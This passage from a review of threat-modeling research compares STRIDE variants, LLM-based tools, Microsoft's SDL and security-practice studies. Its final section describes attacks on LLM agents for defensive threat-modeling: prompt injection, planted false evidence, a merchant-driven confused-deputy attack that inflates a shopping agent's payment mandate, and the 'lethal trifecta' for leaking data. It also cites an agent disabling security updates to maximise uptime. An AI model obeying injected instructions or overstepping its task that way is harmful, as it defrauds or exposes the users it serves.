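None of the differences between the variants in this table is statistically significant, and most of them went in the opposite direction in the replication. The replication teams were smaller, nearly all pairs, and had about two hours instead of four, which probably explains why they found fewer threats. The hourly rates are for whole teams, so they aren't comparable with those in the newspaper study, which were based on the total hours of all team members.

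In the replication, the interaction teams' lead in productivity was a little under half a standard deviation. Most of that lead came from one pair, which reported ten valid threats and 30 invalid ones in 55 minutes. Without that pair, the interaction average falls to about 2.8 threats an hour. Precision was low partly because a threat with no description counted as invalid, even if it was in the right place. One team had 63 of its 70 threats marked invalid, apparently for this reason.

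Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, meaning within 0.5 threats an hour and five percentage points of precision of each other. The data didn't establish equivalence, and they conclude that the variants are not equivalent. That conclusion goes too far, because the data didn't show a difference either, and a small, noisy sample like theirs can fail to show both.

The original experiment found a significant difference in recall, but the replication didn't measure recall, so that result has not been retested. Until then, a team might as well choose the variant it prefers. Most students who worked by interaction said they quite liked that variant, while most of those who worked by element did not like theirs.

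### Looking for the important threats first

In both variants, the team ranks threats at the end, after spending hours on some that it will discard. Extended STRIDE (eSTRIDE) moves the ranking to the start. The team decides which assets matter most and in what way, and marks them on the diagram.

In the ticket service, for example, the team might give high priority to keeping customers' addresses secret. It would then follow the addresses from the customer to the database and on to the support worker, looking for ways they could leak. It would skip denial-of-service threats and any part of the diagram that no high-priority asset passes through.

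Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared eSTRIDE with ordinary STRIDE at two automotive companies. At the first, a multinational vehicle maker, security staff who do threat analysis every day examined a phone app for updating truck software. At the second, which develops and tests self-driving technology, staff who were new to threat modeling examined a simulator for testing vehicle components. Each company had one team of three or four people for each method, and two students also sat in as observers.

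| | Vehicle maker, STRIDE | Vehicle maker, eSTRIDE | Self-driving company, STRIDE | Self-driving company, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Of these, high priority | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Invalid threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Total time | 3h50 | 5h10 | 7h00 | 5h45 |
| Valid threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

At both companies, the eSTRIDE team found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE team, and productivity was about the same. At the vehicle maker, where the researchers could check recordings, the eSTRIDE team didn't find these threats any sooner. It spent two hours and 20 minutes adding assets and priorities to its diagram before the main search began. The difference in precision at that company is less impressive than it looks, because 13 of the STRIDE team's 15 invalid threats had too little detail to assess.

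A narrower search can miss important threats. At the vehicle maker, the eSTRIDE team found all four high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found, and four more. At the self-driving company, the eSTRIDE team missed two of the six high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found.

These results favour eSTRIDE, but there were only two teams per method, so one unusually good analyst could explain much of the difference. The researchers who judged the priorities included eSTRIDE's inventors, although they checked the less obvious cases with the companies. In an earlier version that covered only the vehicle maker, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) explain that they accepted a small sample so that they could watch professionals in realistic sessions. That seems a reasonable trade, since a larger study would probably have had to use students again.

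The method also depends on the team setting sensible priorities. When the STRIDE teams ranked their own threats, the experienced team agreed with the researchers on 73% of them, but the beginners agreed on only 32% and mostly rated threats too highly. Ranking a few assets may be easier than ranking 40 threats, but a team that rates every asset as important will have to do all the work of ordinary STRIDE as well as the extra preparation.

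### Language models as analysts

A language model can draft a threat model quickly, so productivity matters less than the quality of the threats. So far, researchers' findings about quality depend on what they compare the threats with.

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared six tools with human analysts. The tools generated 56 threat models for two applications that use biometric authentication, and software matched their threats to those in four baselines representing novices and experts. The tools' threats somewhat resembled those from human analysts, but the tools performed poorly overall and worst on the expert-level threats. The prompting approach mattered about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability.

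*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested the models o1, o3 and Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. It reports that their output was less deep and reliable than expert work. However, the models found some plausible threats that weren't on the reference list. A strict scorer would count these as mistakes, so scoring against a human reference list can make a tool look less precise than it is.

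In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two applications containing a total of 70 deliberate security flaws and counted how many flaws matched at least one reported threat. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on GPT-5, covered 65 of them (93%). Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules to a diagram, covered 39 (56%).

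The 93% includes two combined runs with extra documentation for one of the applications. Without that documentation, ThreMoLIA covered 53 flaws, or 76%, which is the fairer comparison. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in a bank's AI customer support, but it also covered fewer of the other flaws than ThreMoLIA.

Adamov and colleagues didn't count false positives, so a tool could score very well by listing every attack in a textbook, even though someone would have to read the whole list. They also tested their own product. They renamed the applications in case GPT-5 had seen them in training, but a model might still recognise an application from its structure.

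The gap between these results and those of Mollaeefar and colleagues probably comes largely from the reference answers. Applications built for security practice contain well-known kinds of flaws, which should be easier for a model to find because its training data describes them many times. Experts writing reference answers may add threats specific to one design.

Some experiments test the narrower skill of sorting threats into STRIDE's categories. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) had five models classify threats to 5G phone networks, and the best accuracy was 72%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 had higher precision but lower recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonar. All five models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

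*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight language models and found that those adapted to telecommunications or cybersecurity didn't consistently beat general ones. Using several models together may be more promising. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that having models simulate a team discussion about privacy threats can improve both accuracy and coverage.

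Most product teams would use a model as an assistant, so the most useful experiment would compare people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a plan for a similar experiment, in which participants judge whether threats are valid rather than find threats themselves. They do this with or without a diagram and with or without a model's advice. The paper reports a pilot with 41 students, but only a plan for the main study with practitioners.

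The closest results come from other security tasks. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) studied 58 people trying to spot phishing emails or network intrusions. With a language model's help, they raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. But they only had to classify emails or connections they were shown, whereas an analyst listing threats gets no clue from the list about which ones are missing. Participants also relied more on the model when the task was more complex, which is when beginners are least able to check its answers.

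On the blog Shostack + Friends, Shostack criticises a chatbot's threat model as "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". One of his objections, that it starts with assets and attackers instead of his own four questions, is partly a matter of taste. Invented details are a more serious problem. Bakka (2025), in *Applicability and Validity of AI-Driven Threat Modelling Tools*, found that some tools listed assets that weren't in the system, and concluded that the tools are useful as assistants but not on their own. An outside reviewer might miss an invented database that someone who knows the product would notice quickly.

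### Whether the missed threats matter

A recall of 0.36 means that a team found 36% of the threats that apply to a product, not that it would foresee 36% of its future incidents. Suppose that 60 threats apply, the team finds 22 of them, and attackers only ever use five of the 60. The team's recall is 0.37 whether it found all five or none of them. Experienced analysts presumably do better than chance at finding those five, because they have seen which attacks people use, but these experiments didn't follow any system into use to test that. The automotive study's counts of high-priority threats are closer to what a company cares about, although a priority is still a forecast.

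A valid threat can also be useless to the people who have to fix it. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues argue that a good description identifies the design flaw, proposes a mitigation, explains why the threat matters and fits the particular system. In their example, STRIDE-GPT, a tool based on a language model, listed keeping a log of all login attempts as a threat, although it is a mitigation.

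Older tools have similar problems. In *I'm Getting Information that I Can Act on Now*, Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024) showed 15 practitioners the reports that Microsoft's tool and OWASP Threat Dragon generated for a vaccination records system. Some Threat Dragon entries had descriptions like "A generic tampering threat". The participants wanted specific threats and mitigations and a way to tell which were urgent, but the reports didn't give them enough of these to make decisions confidently.

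The newspaper study offers a little evidence that looking for threats can improve a design. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements both before and after using STRIDE. Before using it, every team neglected authentication, even though the researchers had explicitly asked for it. Afterwards, the teams required measures such as hard-to-guess passwords, secure channels for sending them and sessions that time out. However, no comparison group revised its requirements without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt.

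## Field records on whether early security review reduces incidents

Threat modeling experiments end when the analysts hand in their lists of threats. To find out whether that work prevented any incidents, researchers would have to follow a real system for months or years, and few have done so. Most of the available records are of vulnerabilities or blocked attacks, which are easier to count than incidents that didn't happen.

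### Threat modeling at New York City Cyber Command

New York City Cyber Command protects the computers of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. In 2017, Stevens and colleagues taught a threat-modeling method called Center of Gravity to 25 people at Cyber Command, over a third of its staff. None had applied a threat-modeling method before. Each person took a one-hour class, then had a one-hour session to apply the method to their own job. The analysis took 37 minutes on average.

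The participants proposed 147 mitigation strategies. They said 33% were new, 31% improved on something the city already did, and 36% were already in place. Stevens and colleagues describe 64% as new, but that figure combines the first two groups. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats named in them, though only 16 had enough detail to implement immediately.

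Thirty days later, 20 participants said they used ideas from the method in their daily work, and 21 said they had implemented at least one of their strategies. The organisation eventually introduced eight kinds of measure, and Stevens and colleagues had access to 120 days of records for three of them:

- Staff installed 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring. The sensors picked up 541 intrusion attempts, 194 of them of high or critical severity.
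- Staff turned on multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, for 80 accounts. Someone abroad tried to hijack seven privileged accounts and failed at the second step on five of them. The other two locked after too many wrong passwords.
- The city held a 24-hour bug bounty, in which 17 outside researchers looked for flaws in one of its web services. They found three unknown vulnerabilities, and the city fixed them.

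The five accounts are the most convincing result, because an attacker who reaches the second step has presumably entered the right password and would probably have got in if that step hadn't been there.

The 541 intrusion attempts are harder to interpret. Nobody had counted attempts on those computers before the sensors were installed, so the count was bound to rise afterward. The engineer in charge of the sensors said that all 541 could have led to a successful attack or a loss of service, but that covers a wide range of probabilities. Some attempts may also have come from infections that predated the sensors. The outside researchers found the three vulnerabilities by testing running software, and the decision to hold that test came from threat modeling.

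The study had no control group, so we can't know what the city would have done anyway. Multi-factor login was already a standard recommendation in 2017. Cyber Command was also new. It absorbed the city's previous security division halfway through the study, and a reorganisation like that can easily bring new money and attention. Some participants may have used their session to recommend things they had wanted for years. A useful comparison group would have spent the same two hours discussing the city's weaknesses without any particular method.

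Stevens and colleagues point out that the city already followed the applicable security standards, and these hadn't led it to adopt the measures. This is a reasonable argument that the exercise prompted people to act. The timing also fits, since six participants set up a board of urgent priorities within a week of their sessions.

But Cyber Command was a running organisation whose staff knew which computers lacked sensors and could install them without redesigning anything. A product team before launch has no attack logs to learn from, and fixes may delay the release. The New York results are therefore encouraging about whether people act on the threats they find, but they provide little evidence on whether a design review can foresee problems in a product that nobody has used.

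### Microsoft before and after the SDL

Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to use large parts of the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). In an interview published by Microsoft (2005), its security manager Michael Howard said that Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000 had in its first year.

It isn't entirely clear what the 63% refers to. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) made the same comparison using security bulletins, the notices Microsoft issues with its fixes. One bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) reported 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Server 2003, a fall of 61%, so Howard may have been counting bulletins too.

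Either way, the fall is large, but threat modeling was only one of the changes. The SDL also includes yearly security training, coding standards, tools that scan code for errors, code reviews, fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input to see whether it breaks) and a final review by a separate team. Any of these could have lowered the count. Microsoft's central security team considered threat modeling the most important part, and argued that bug counts understate its value because it prevents some bugs from being created. That may be true, but Lipner and Howard present the ranking as opinion, and there is no way to count the bugs that threat modeling prevented.

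Windows Server 2003 is also an odd example of early review, because Microsoft began its "security push", which included threat modeling, in early 2002, when the software was functionally complete and in user testing. Lipner and Howard call this timing a historical accident. The first products to go through the whole Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) from the start came out in November 2005. The most famous figure for the SDL therefore comes mainly from a large effort late in development.

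Some of the improvement probably came from turning features off by default. The final review significantly changed Server 2003's default settings. In two years, its web server had only one security bulletin, for a component that Windows didn't install by default. A flaw in an optional component puts fewer customers at risk and may get a lower severity rating, so the number of critical and important vulnerabilities can fall even if the code has just as many flaws. Reducing exposure is still a benefit, and a design review is a good time to ask which features should be off.

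Microsoft's SQL Server team held a security push before releasing a package of fixes for SQL Server 2000. Lipner and Howard compared the security bulletins from the 24 months before and after the release, did the same for the mail server Exchange over 18 months, and reported significant improvements in both products. Comparing a product with itself is fairer than comparing two versions of Windows. However, teams are most likely to hold a security push after an unusually bad period, and such periods tend to end even without one. An article that Microsoft later quoted said that SQL Server and Microsoft's web server had gone from dozens of exploits a year to "barely a handful over five years", but the quotation includes no counts for either product.

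Howard's *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture* reported about 50% fewer vulnerabilities in Windows Vista than in Windows XP Service Pack 2, even though Vista had more code. The drop is more impressive because XP Service Pack 2 had already received a lot of security work. But XP Service Pack 2 was established and probably had many more users, so attackers had less reason to study Vista.

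Softpedia describes another comparison, by Microsoft's Jeff Jones, of each system's first year on the market. This avoids comparing a new system with an old one, but it compares 2002 with 2007, and the count alone doesn't show how much people were searching each system for flaws. If more people were looking by 2007, and with better tools, the comparison understates Vista's improvement, but if they had moved on to other targets, such as browsers or web applications, it overstates the improvement.

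Microsoft issued 72 security bulletins across all its products in 2002 and 45 in 2004, before any product had been through the complete SDL. The security pushes may explain some of that decline, but Server 2003 may also have benefited from a wider trend.

Nearly all of these figures come from Microsoft, which was selling the products and promoting the SDL. Microsoft also decided when to issue a bulletin and how to rate each flaw's severity. It rated the Windows 2000 bulletins retrospectively, because it had no formal severity scale when that system came out.

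Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* cites a more independent test by the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, who used fuzzing to find 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 but only seven in Office 2010. He tested both versions in the same way, so changes in how much attention each received don't affect the comparison. But fuzzing is part of the SDL, so Kaminsky was looking for the kind of flaw that Microsoft's tools were designed to find. His results are therefore only weak evidence for threat modeling, though they are good evidence for fuzzing.

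Lipner and Howard briefly mention a check that is more relevant to design. While developing XP Service Pack 2, Microsoft looked at vulnerabilities that outsiders had reported in older versions of Windows and found that security changes it had already planned would eliminate a significant number of them. The planners hadn't designed the changes around those reports, so the check resembles what an early review is supposed to do. Lipner and Howard don't say how many vulnerabilities the changes eliminated or missed.

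Vulnerability counts are also a poor measure of incidents. One flaw can lead to thousands of break-ins if customers don't install the fix, so a 63% fall in vulnerabilities could mean a much larger or smaller fall in incidents. Howard accepted that people could debate the merits of vulnerability counts, but called them "the only concrete metric we have".

Lipner and Howard say it is "premature" to claim conclusively that the SDL improves security, although their conclusion calls it effective at reducing vulnerabilities. It probably was effective, since vulnerability counts fell in several products, but it is unknown how much threat modeling contributed.

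### Security practices and vulnerability counts across projects

Microsoft's history alone can't separate the effect of the SDL from everything else happening at the company, but studies of many projects can at least compare those that use a practice with those that don't. These studies usually use the OpenSSF Scorecard, which inspects a project's GitHub page and scores it from 0 to 10 on each of 18 practices, such as reviewing code changes and publishing a security policy.

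Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, examined 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages. Packages with higher total scores for security practices had more reported vulnerabilities, contrary to what the researchers expected. Each extra point was associated with about half a vulnerability more. The relationship was weak, and the total score explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts. Models that used the individual practices explained a little more, but at most 12%.

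A vulnerability is reported only if a flaw exists and somebody finds and reports it. Careful projects may attract more people who do so, so the correlation doesn't show that security practices cause vulnerabilities. The packages in the study averaged 72 million downloads and more than 400 direct dependents. Popular software attracts attackers and researchers, and its maintainers have more reason to adopt good practices. Zahan and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that projects with more developers have more vulnerabilities. Some practices could directly raise the number of reported vulnerabilities. A security policy often tells people how to report a flaw, so a project that publishes one may hear about flaws that would otherwise go unreported.

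The study also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it left out any package whose practices had prevented vulnerabilities entirely. The scores described each package at one moment, but the vulnerabilities came from its whole history, so a project that adopted code review in response to a flaw would be recorded as having both.

*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) addressed several of these problems. It covered 146,951 repositories of JavaScript packages, including many with no known vulnerabilities. It counted only vulnerabilities still open at the time, but included those in each project's dependencies. It also accounted for age, size, popularity, number of dependencies and developer activity.

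This time, when Zahan and Williams matched repositories above the median score with similar ones below it, the higher-scoring repositories had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities. Repositories had a mean of 16.4 open vulnerabilities and a median of one.

The new result is more believable than the old one, but part of it may be circular. The total score is a weighted average of all 18 checks, and one of them is whether the project has unfixed vulnerabilities, so a project with many open vulnerabilities scores lower by definition. Zahan and Williams avoid this problem when they look at practices individually. Of the five practices that best predicted the number of vulnerabilities, four were associated with fewer vulnerabilities and one, code review, was associated with more.

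They suggest that code review helps people detect vulnerabilities, which is plausible. But if we take a lower count as evidence that a practice prevents flaws and a higher count as evidence that it finds them, we can't use the count to judge whether the practice works. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know who found each flaw, when, and whether anyone had exploited it.

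Results on how quickly projects updated vulnerable dependencies were also mixed. Higher scores were associated with faster updates in a regression, but higher-scoring projects took about 75 days longer in the matched comparison. Zahan and Williams found that with more practices in place, larger, newer projects updated faster, while smaller, older ones updated more slowly. They suggest that the practices may add overhead that small projects struggle to handle.

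All the 2025 data came from a single point in time, so it can't show whether the practices came before the improvement. Money and experienced developers might explain both. A team can also lower its count of open vulnerabilities by promptly updating third-party code, without thinking about its own design.

None of Scorecard's 18 checks tests whether anyone threat modeled the project. This is understandable, because a program can detect a policy file much more easily than a useful conversation about a diagram. These studies therefore support threat modeling only to the extent that it resembles the practices they measured. Code review, perhaps the closest of those practices, had the least favourable result.

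### Whether late fixes cost 100 times more

Early review could be worthwhile even if it prevented few incidents, if it made fixes much cheaper. Shostack argued that it does, but gave no figure. Others often say that a mistake costs up to 100 times more to fix late in development or after release than at the start.

Many people attribute the numbers to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". The security company Synopsys, for instance, cites the institute for the claim that a bug costs six times more to fix during implementation than during design. The newsletter Computer Things says the institute's study doesn't exist. Laurent Bossavit, who traced the citations in *Rubric*, found that the institute was an IBM training programme, not a research body. If there was ever any project data, it dates from 1981 or earlier. Bossavit also found the claim cited in a 2007 book on security metrics.

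The claim also has a more respectable source, Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation they found to that book or to Boehm's related work. Boehm used data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s. His curve for large projects does rise about a hundredfold, but his curve for small projects is much flatter. The original data points are no longer available.

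Later writers made the evidence look stronger than it was. Menzies and colleagues examined a table in a 2004 paper on NASA projects that lists nine sets of figures as the results of studies. Only Boehm's figures came from real project data. Four sets were made-up examples, and another came from a pen-and-paper exercise. Bossavit's *Diseased disciplines* describes a similar case, in which someone misquoted a chart and almost reversed the original claim. The study behind the chart hadn't accurately recorded how long the fixes took and had borrowed averages from other studies.

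Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their time by the minute, along with the phase in which each defect began and the phase in which they removed it. These are some of the median times per defect, in minutes:

| Where the defect began | First review of that work | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
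| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Some late fixes took longer, but far less than 100 times longer, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant. The exception was defects from the planning phase, which took three times as long to resolve in unit testing as in a requirements review. The 90th-percentile fix time for requirements defects also tripled, from 42 minutes in the first review to 126 minutes in system testing.

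These results are strong evidence against a universal law, but they don't rule out large increases in some projects. The times varied so much that a real doubling could easily have gone unnoticed. The projects were mostly small, with a median length of about two months and a median team of six, and even Boehm's curve was flatter for small projects. All the teams used a process that emphasises early inspection and had removed 44% of their defects before coding, perhaps including the worst ones. Two of the researchers worked for the organisation that developed the process.

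More importantly, the data stop before delivery, so they don't include the cost of distributing a fix to customers or dealing with a breach. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases even before delivery, so the data should have shown some sign of them. This is a good answer to the older studies, but the cost of a fix after launch is still unmeasured. In an earlier series of workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM gave ratios of 137 and 117 to one for large projects after delivery, but they didn't provide the data.

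Unlike ordinary defects, design flaws might take much longer to fix after launch, because so much of the system depends on the flawed design. In the ticket service, adding a forgotten length check takes about as long before launch as after it. But if the service identifies customers only by their email address, and the team discovers after launch that strangers can impersonate them, it may have to introduce accounts, change the database, move every open ticket and persuade customers to register.

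Menzies and colleagues cite much lower figures than 100 for this. In a missile defence system with a million lines of code, changes to the design, including its architecture, took about twice as much effort as changes to the implementation and tests. Boehm attributed this low ratio to the team's efforts to remove architectural risks early, so a less careful team might have needed more effort. In the 171 projects, design defects were only a little harder to fix late, but few projects that short would have had much architecture to change. Microsoft's security pushes of 2002 significantly affected teams' plans, resources and schedules, which suggests that late security work can be disruptive.

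A comparison of early and late fixes can also leave out the effort of finding the problems. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* notes that finding a mistake early sometimes costs more than finding it later. In the first two years of the newspaper study, the average team spent about 25 hours finding 21 valid threats. If it had fixed 60% of them, it would have spent about two hours of review per fixed threat. Faster fixes alone would therefore justify the review only if each one saved at least two hours, but the differences in the table above are at most 20 minutes.

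This rough calculation mixes students' threats with professionals' defects, so the exact figures don't matter much. But it suggests that catching ordinary defects a few weeks sooner isn't enough to justify threat modeling. The review also has to find some flaws that would be unusually expensive to change, or prevent some harm after launch.

### An illustrative estimate of incidents prevented

None of these records gives the share of incidents that early review prevents. The four-link chain can at least show what different assumptions would imply. Suppose that half of incidents have causes that are visible in the design, teams find 36% of those causes, they fix 60% of what they find, and 80% of the fixes hold:

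P(prevented) = 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.09

Review would then prevent about 9% of incidents. The table shows what happens if the team gets better at finding threats, fixing them, or both.

| Scenario | Visible | Found | Fixed | Holds | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 50% | 36% | 60% | 80% | 9% |
| Better at finding | 50% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 19% |
| Better at fixing | 50% | 36% | 90% | 80% | 13% |
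| Better at both | 50% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 29% |

Only the 36% is a measured figure. It is the students' average recall in the newspaper study, or the share of a threat catalogue that they found. Finding 80% is ambitious but possible, since the best team in that study found more.

The share of visible causes is the most important unknown because it limits how many incidents a team can prevent. Under these assumptions, a team that found and fixed every visible cause would prevent only 40% of incidents. If only a fifth of causes were visible, the figure in the most optimistic row would fall from 29% to about 12%.

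The estimate may also be too high because attackers adapt. Closing one path sometimes only changes how an incident happens, as in the attack tree for the ticket service.

These percentages are much lower than Microsoft's 63%, but the results don't necessarily conflict. The SDL also looked for mistakes in the code, which a design review would mostly miss, and Microsoft counted vulnerabilities.

A review can be worthwhile even if it prevents only a small percentage of incidents. Suppose a product would otherwise have ten incidents, each taking the company 100 hours of work. Preventing 9% of them would save about 90 hours. A review like the newspaper teams' would take 25 hours, plus the time to make the fixes. With only one expected incident, the review would save about nine hours, and the company would need another reason to do it, such as reducing harm to its customers.

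## What LLM agents change, and the methods written for them

The methods described so far all start from a list, such as one of data flows or commands. Such a list is less useful for predicting what an agentic product will do.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

STRIDE treats whatever arrives over a data flow as data. In the ticket service, a customer's message might be too long or contain somebody else's address, but the application never follows instructions in it. In an agentic product, any flow that carries a stranger's words can also carry commands, because of prompt injection. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse" and count it among six basic mechanisms behind threats to agents.

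In another of their mechanisms, an attacker can plant false evidence, such as a doctored webpage, and the agent may then make a bad decision while still pursuing its user's goal. A filter that looks for hidden commands would probably miss this attack because it doesn't need any.

Trust boundaries are also harder to place. A message crosses the ticket service's boundary once, but a message in an agent's context can affect every later tool call. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore advises teams to treat the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary. If the agent has long-term memory, the message may also resurface in a different conversation, so a threat model that covers only one conversation can miss part of an attack.

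The older methods also assume that the same input leads to the same action. A STRIDE analyst decides whether a threat applies, but an agent may take a harmful action in only about one of 500 attempts. Testing can't easily rule out such a rare failure. When no failures are seen, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of trials. A team that runs a scenario 300 times without seeing a harmful action can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1% for the wording it tried.

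Data flows are a problem too, because the agent chooses them at run time. Suppose an agent sends data to and receives data from each of 20 tools. The diagram has 40 flows, and the three STRIDE categories that apply to each flow give 120 flow-threat pairs to examine, which is tedious but possible. But whatever one tool returns can influence a later call to any tool, so there are 20 × 20 = 400 possible paths from a tool's output to a later tool call. The diagram shows all of these only as arrows into and out of a single circle, so it doesn't highlight the path from a stranger's email to the tool that sends messages.

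The threats also depend on how a company assembles the product. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) analyzes the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's scheme for letting shopping agents pay for things. AP2 leaves many choices to the companies that use it, such as whether several parties' agents share the same tools. The paper distinguishes five architectures because each exposes at least one threat that the earlier ones don't.

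### The confused deputy

The last assumption, that a program does harm only if it breaks or someone gains access they shouldn't have, doesn't hold for agents, because an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions.

Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. His deputy was a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user told it to save output to a file in that directory that held the company's billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and nothing in the system checked whose request it was carrying out.

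An agent is an unusually easy deputy to confuse, because a stranger can give it a new purpose in plain English. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate this with a shopping agent. In AP2, the user's approval takes the form of a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy. The attack goes like this:

1. A user asks the agent to buy one camera for no more than $50.
2. A dishonest merchant's catalogue says that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom". The merchant's quoting tool returns a price range of $50 to $80, and the agent copies the range into the mandate.
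3. A second agent should flag any amount above the user's limit. But a recent change to its prompt lets it accept deviations that the context seems to justify, and the merchant has supplied a justification.
4. The user sees the $80 ceiling described as checkout headroom, gets no warning and approves it.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera.

The attack used no forged signatures or stolen passwords, and every signature check passed. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so their result shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

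The standard defence is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. This limits the damage but can't prevent all of it, since an agent that sends emails needs permission to send them. For the camera attack, Aviv and colleagues also recommend that the approval screen compare the maximum price with the user's limit and reject anything higher. Ordinary code can do that because the limit is a number, but it would have no number to compare if the user had asked for "a good camera at a fair price".

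### Whether STRIDE is obsolete

*Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that an agent's reasoning and autonomous operation fall outside STRIDE, PASTA and the lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. If that is right, a team might be better off starting again with a method written for agents.

STRIDE's categories mostly describe what an attack achieves, which agents haven't changed much. If instructions injected into an email make an assistant forward bank statements to a stranger, the result is information disclosure. The confused deputy fits reasonably well under elevation of privilege, because the attacker gets something done that they had no right to do. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) keeps all six categories and reinterprets them for language models. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh, for attacks specific to agents. Even *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025),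 which introduced the rival method MAESTRO, calls STRIDE a good starting point that needs "significant augmentation".

STRIDE is weaker on causes, since none of its six categories prompts an analyst to ask what happens if the agent misunderstands its task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a reboot. STRIDE already tended to miss accidents in ordinary software, but accidents matter more when the software makes so many decisions.

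Aviv and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test. They used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to AP2. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, the automated tool that Verreydt and colleagues criticised, once for each of the five architectures. It generated 124 threats. Another language model judged which catalogue entries those threats covered, and the researchers checked every match.

| Kind of threat | Covered fully | Covered partly | Missed | Total |
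|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mandate doesn't reflect what the user wanted | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| The system credits an approval to the wrong party | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| A component or the source of trust is illegitimate | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| The system loses track of the transaction's state | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Nobody can prove who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE-GPT covered two-thirds of the catalogue at least partly, which suggests that STRIDE isn't obsolete. It did best on approvals credited to the wrong party, which STRIDE calls spoofing. It did worst on threats to accountability, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories. A missing category can't explain those gaps, so adding a seventh probably wouldn't close them all.

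The comparison favours MAESTRO, because the catalogue served as the answer key. It also compares researchers who studied the protocol in depth with five automated runs. But all 124 of STRIDE-GPT's threats matched something in the catalogue, so it found nothing that the researchers had overlooked. Two outside experts confirmed that the 16 missed threats were valid and distinct, but nobody rechecked whether STRIDE-GPT had missed them. The result supports extending STRIDE rather than discarding it, though it is stronger evidence about one tool than about what a person could do with the method.

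### Two rules about combinations

Reviewers can look for dangerous combinations of abilities, since they can't check millions of possible sequences of tool calls. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes one such combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak the private data, because the untrusted content may contain instructions about what to take and where to send it.

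A team can check for the trifecta using only the list of tools. It marks each tool with the abilities it provides and then combines the marks:

abilities(agent) = abilities(tool 1) ∪ abilities(tool 2) ∪ … ∪ abilities(tool n)

If the combined set contains all three, some sequence of calls could leak data, and the team doesn't need to work out which one. With 20 tools, the team makes 20 short decisions instead of checking 3.2 million sequences. The email assistant fails because it can send mail and its mailbox holds private data and strangers' messages. Removing any one ability breaks the combination. For example, an assistant that drafts replies but can't send them could still be useful.

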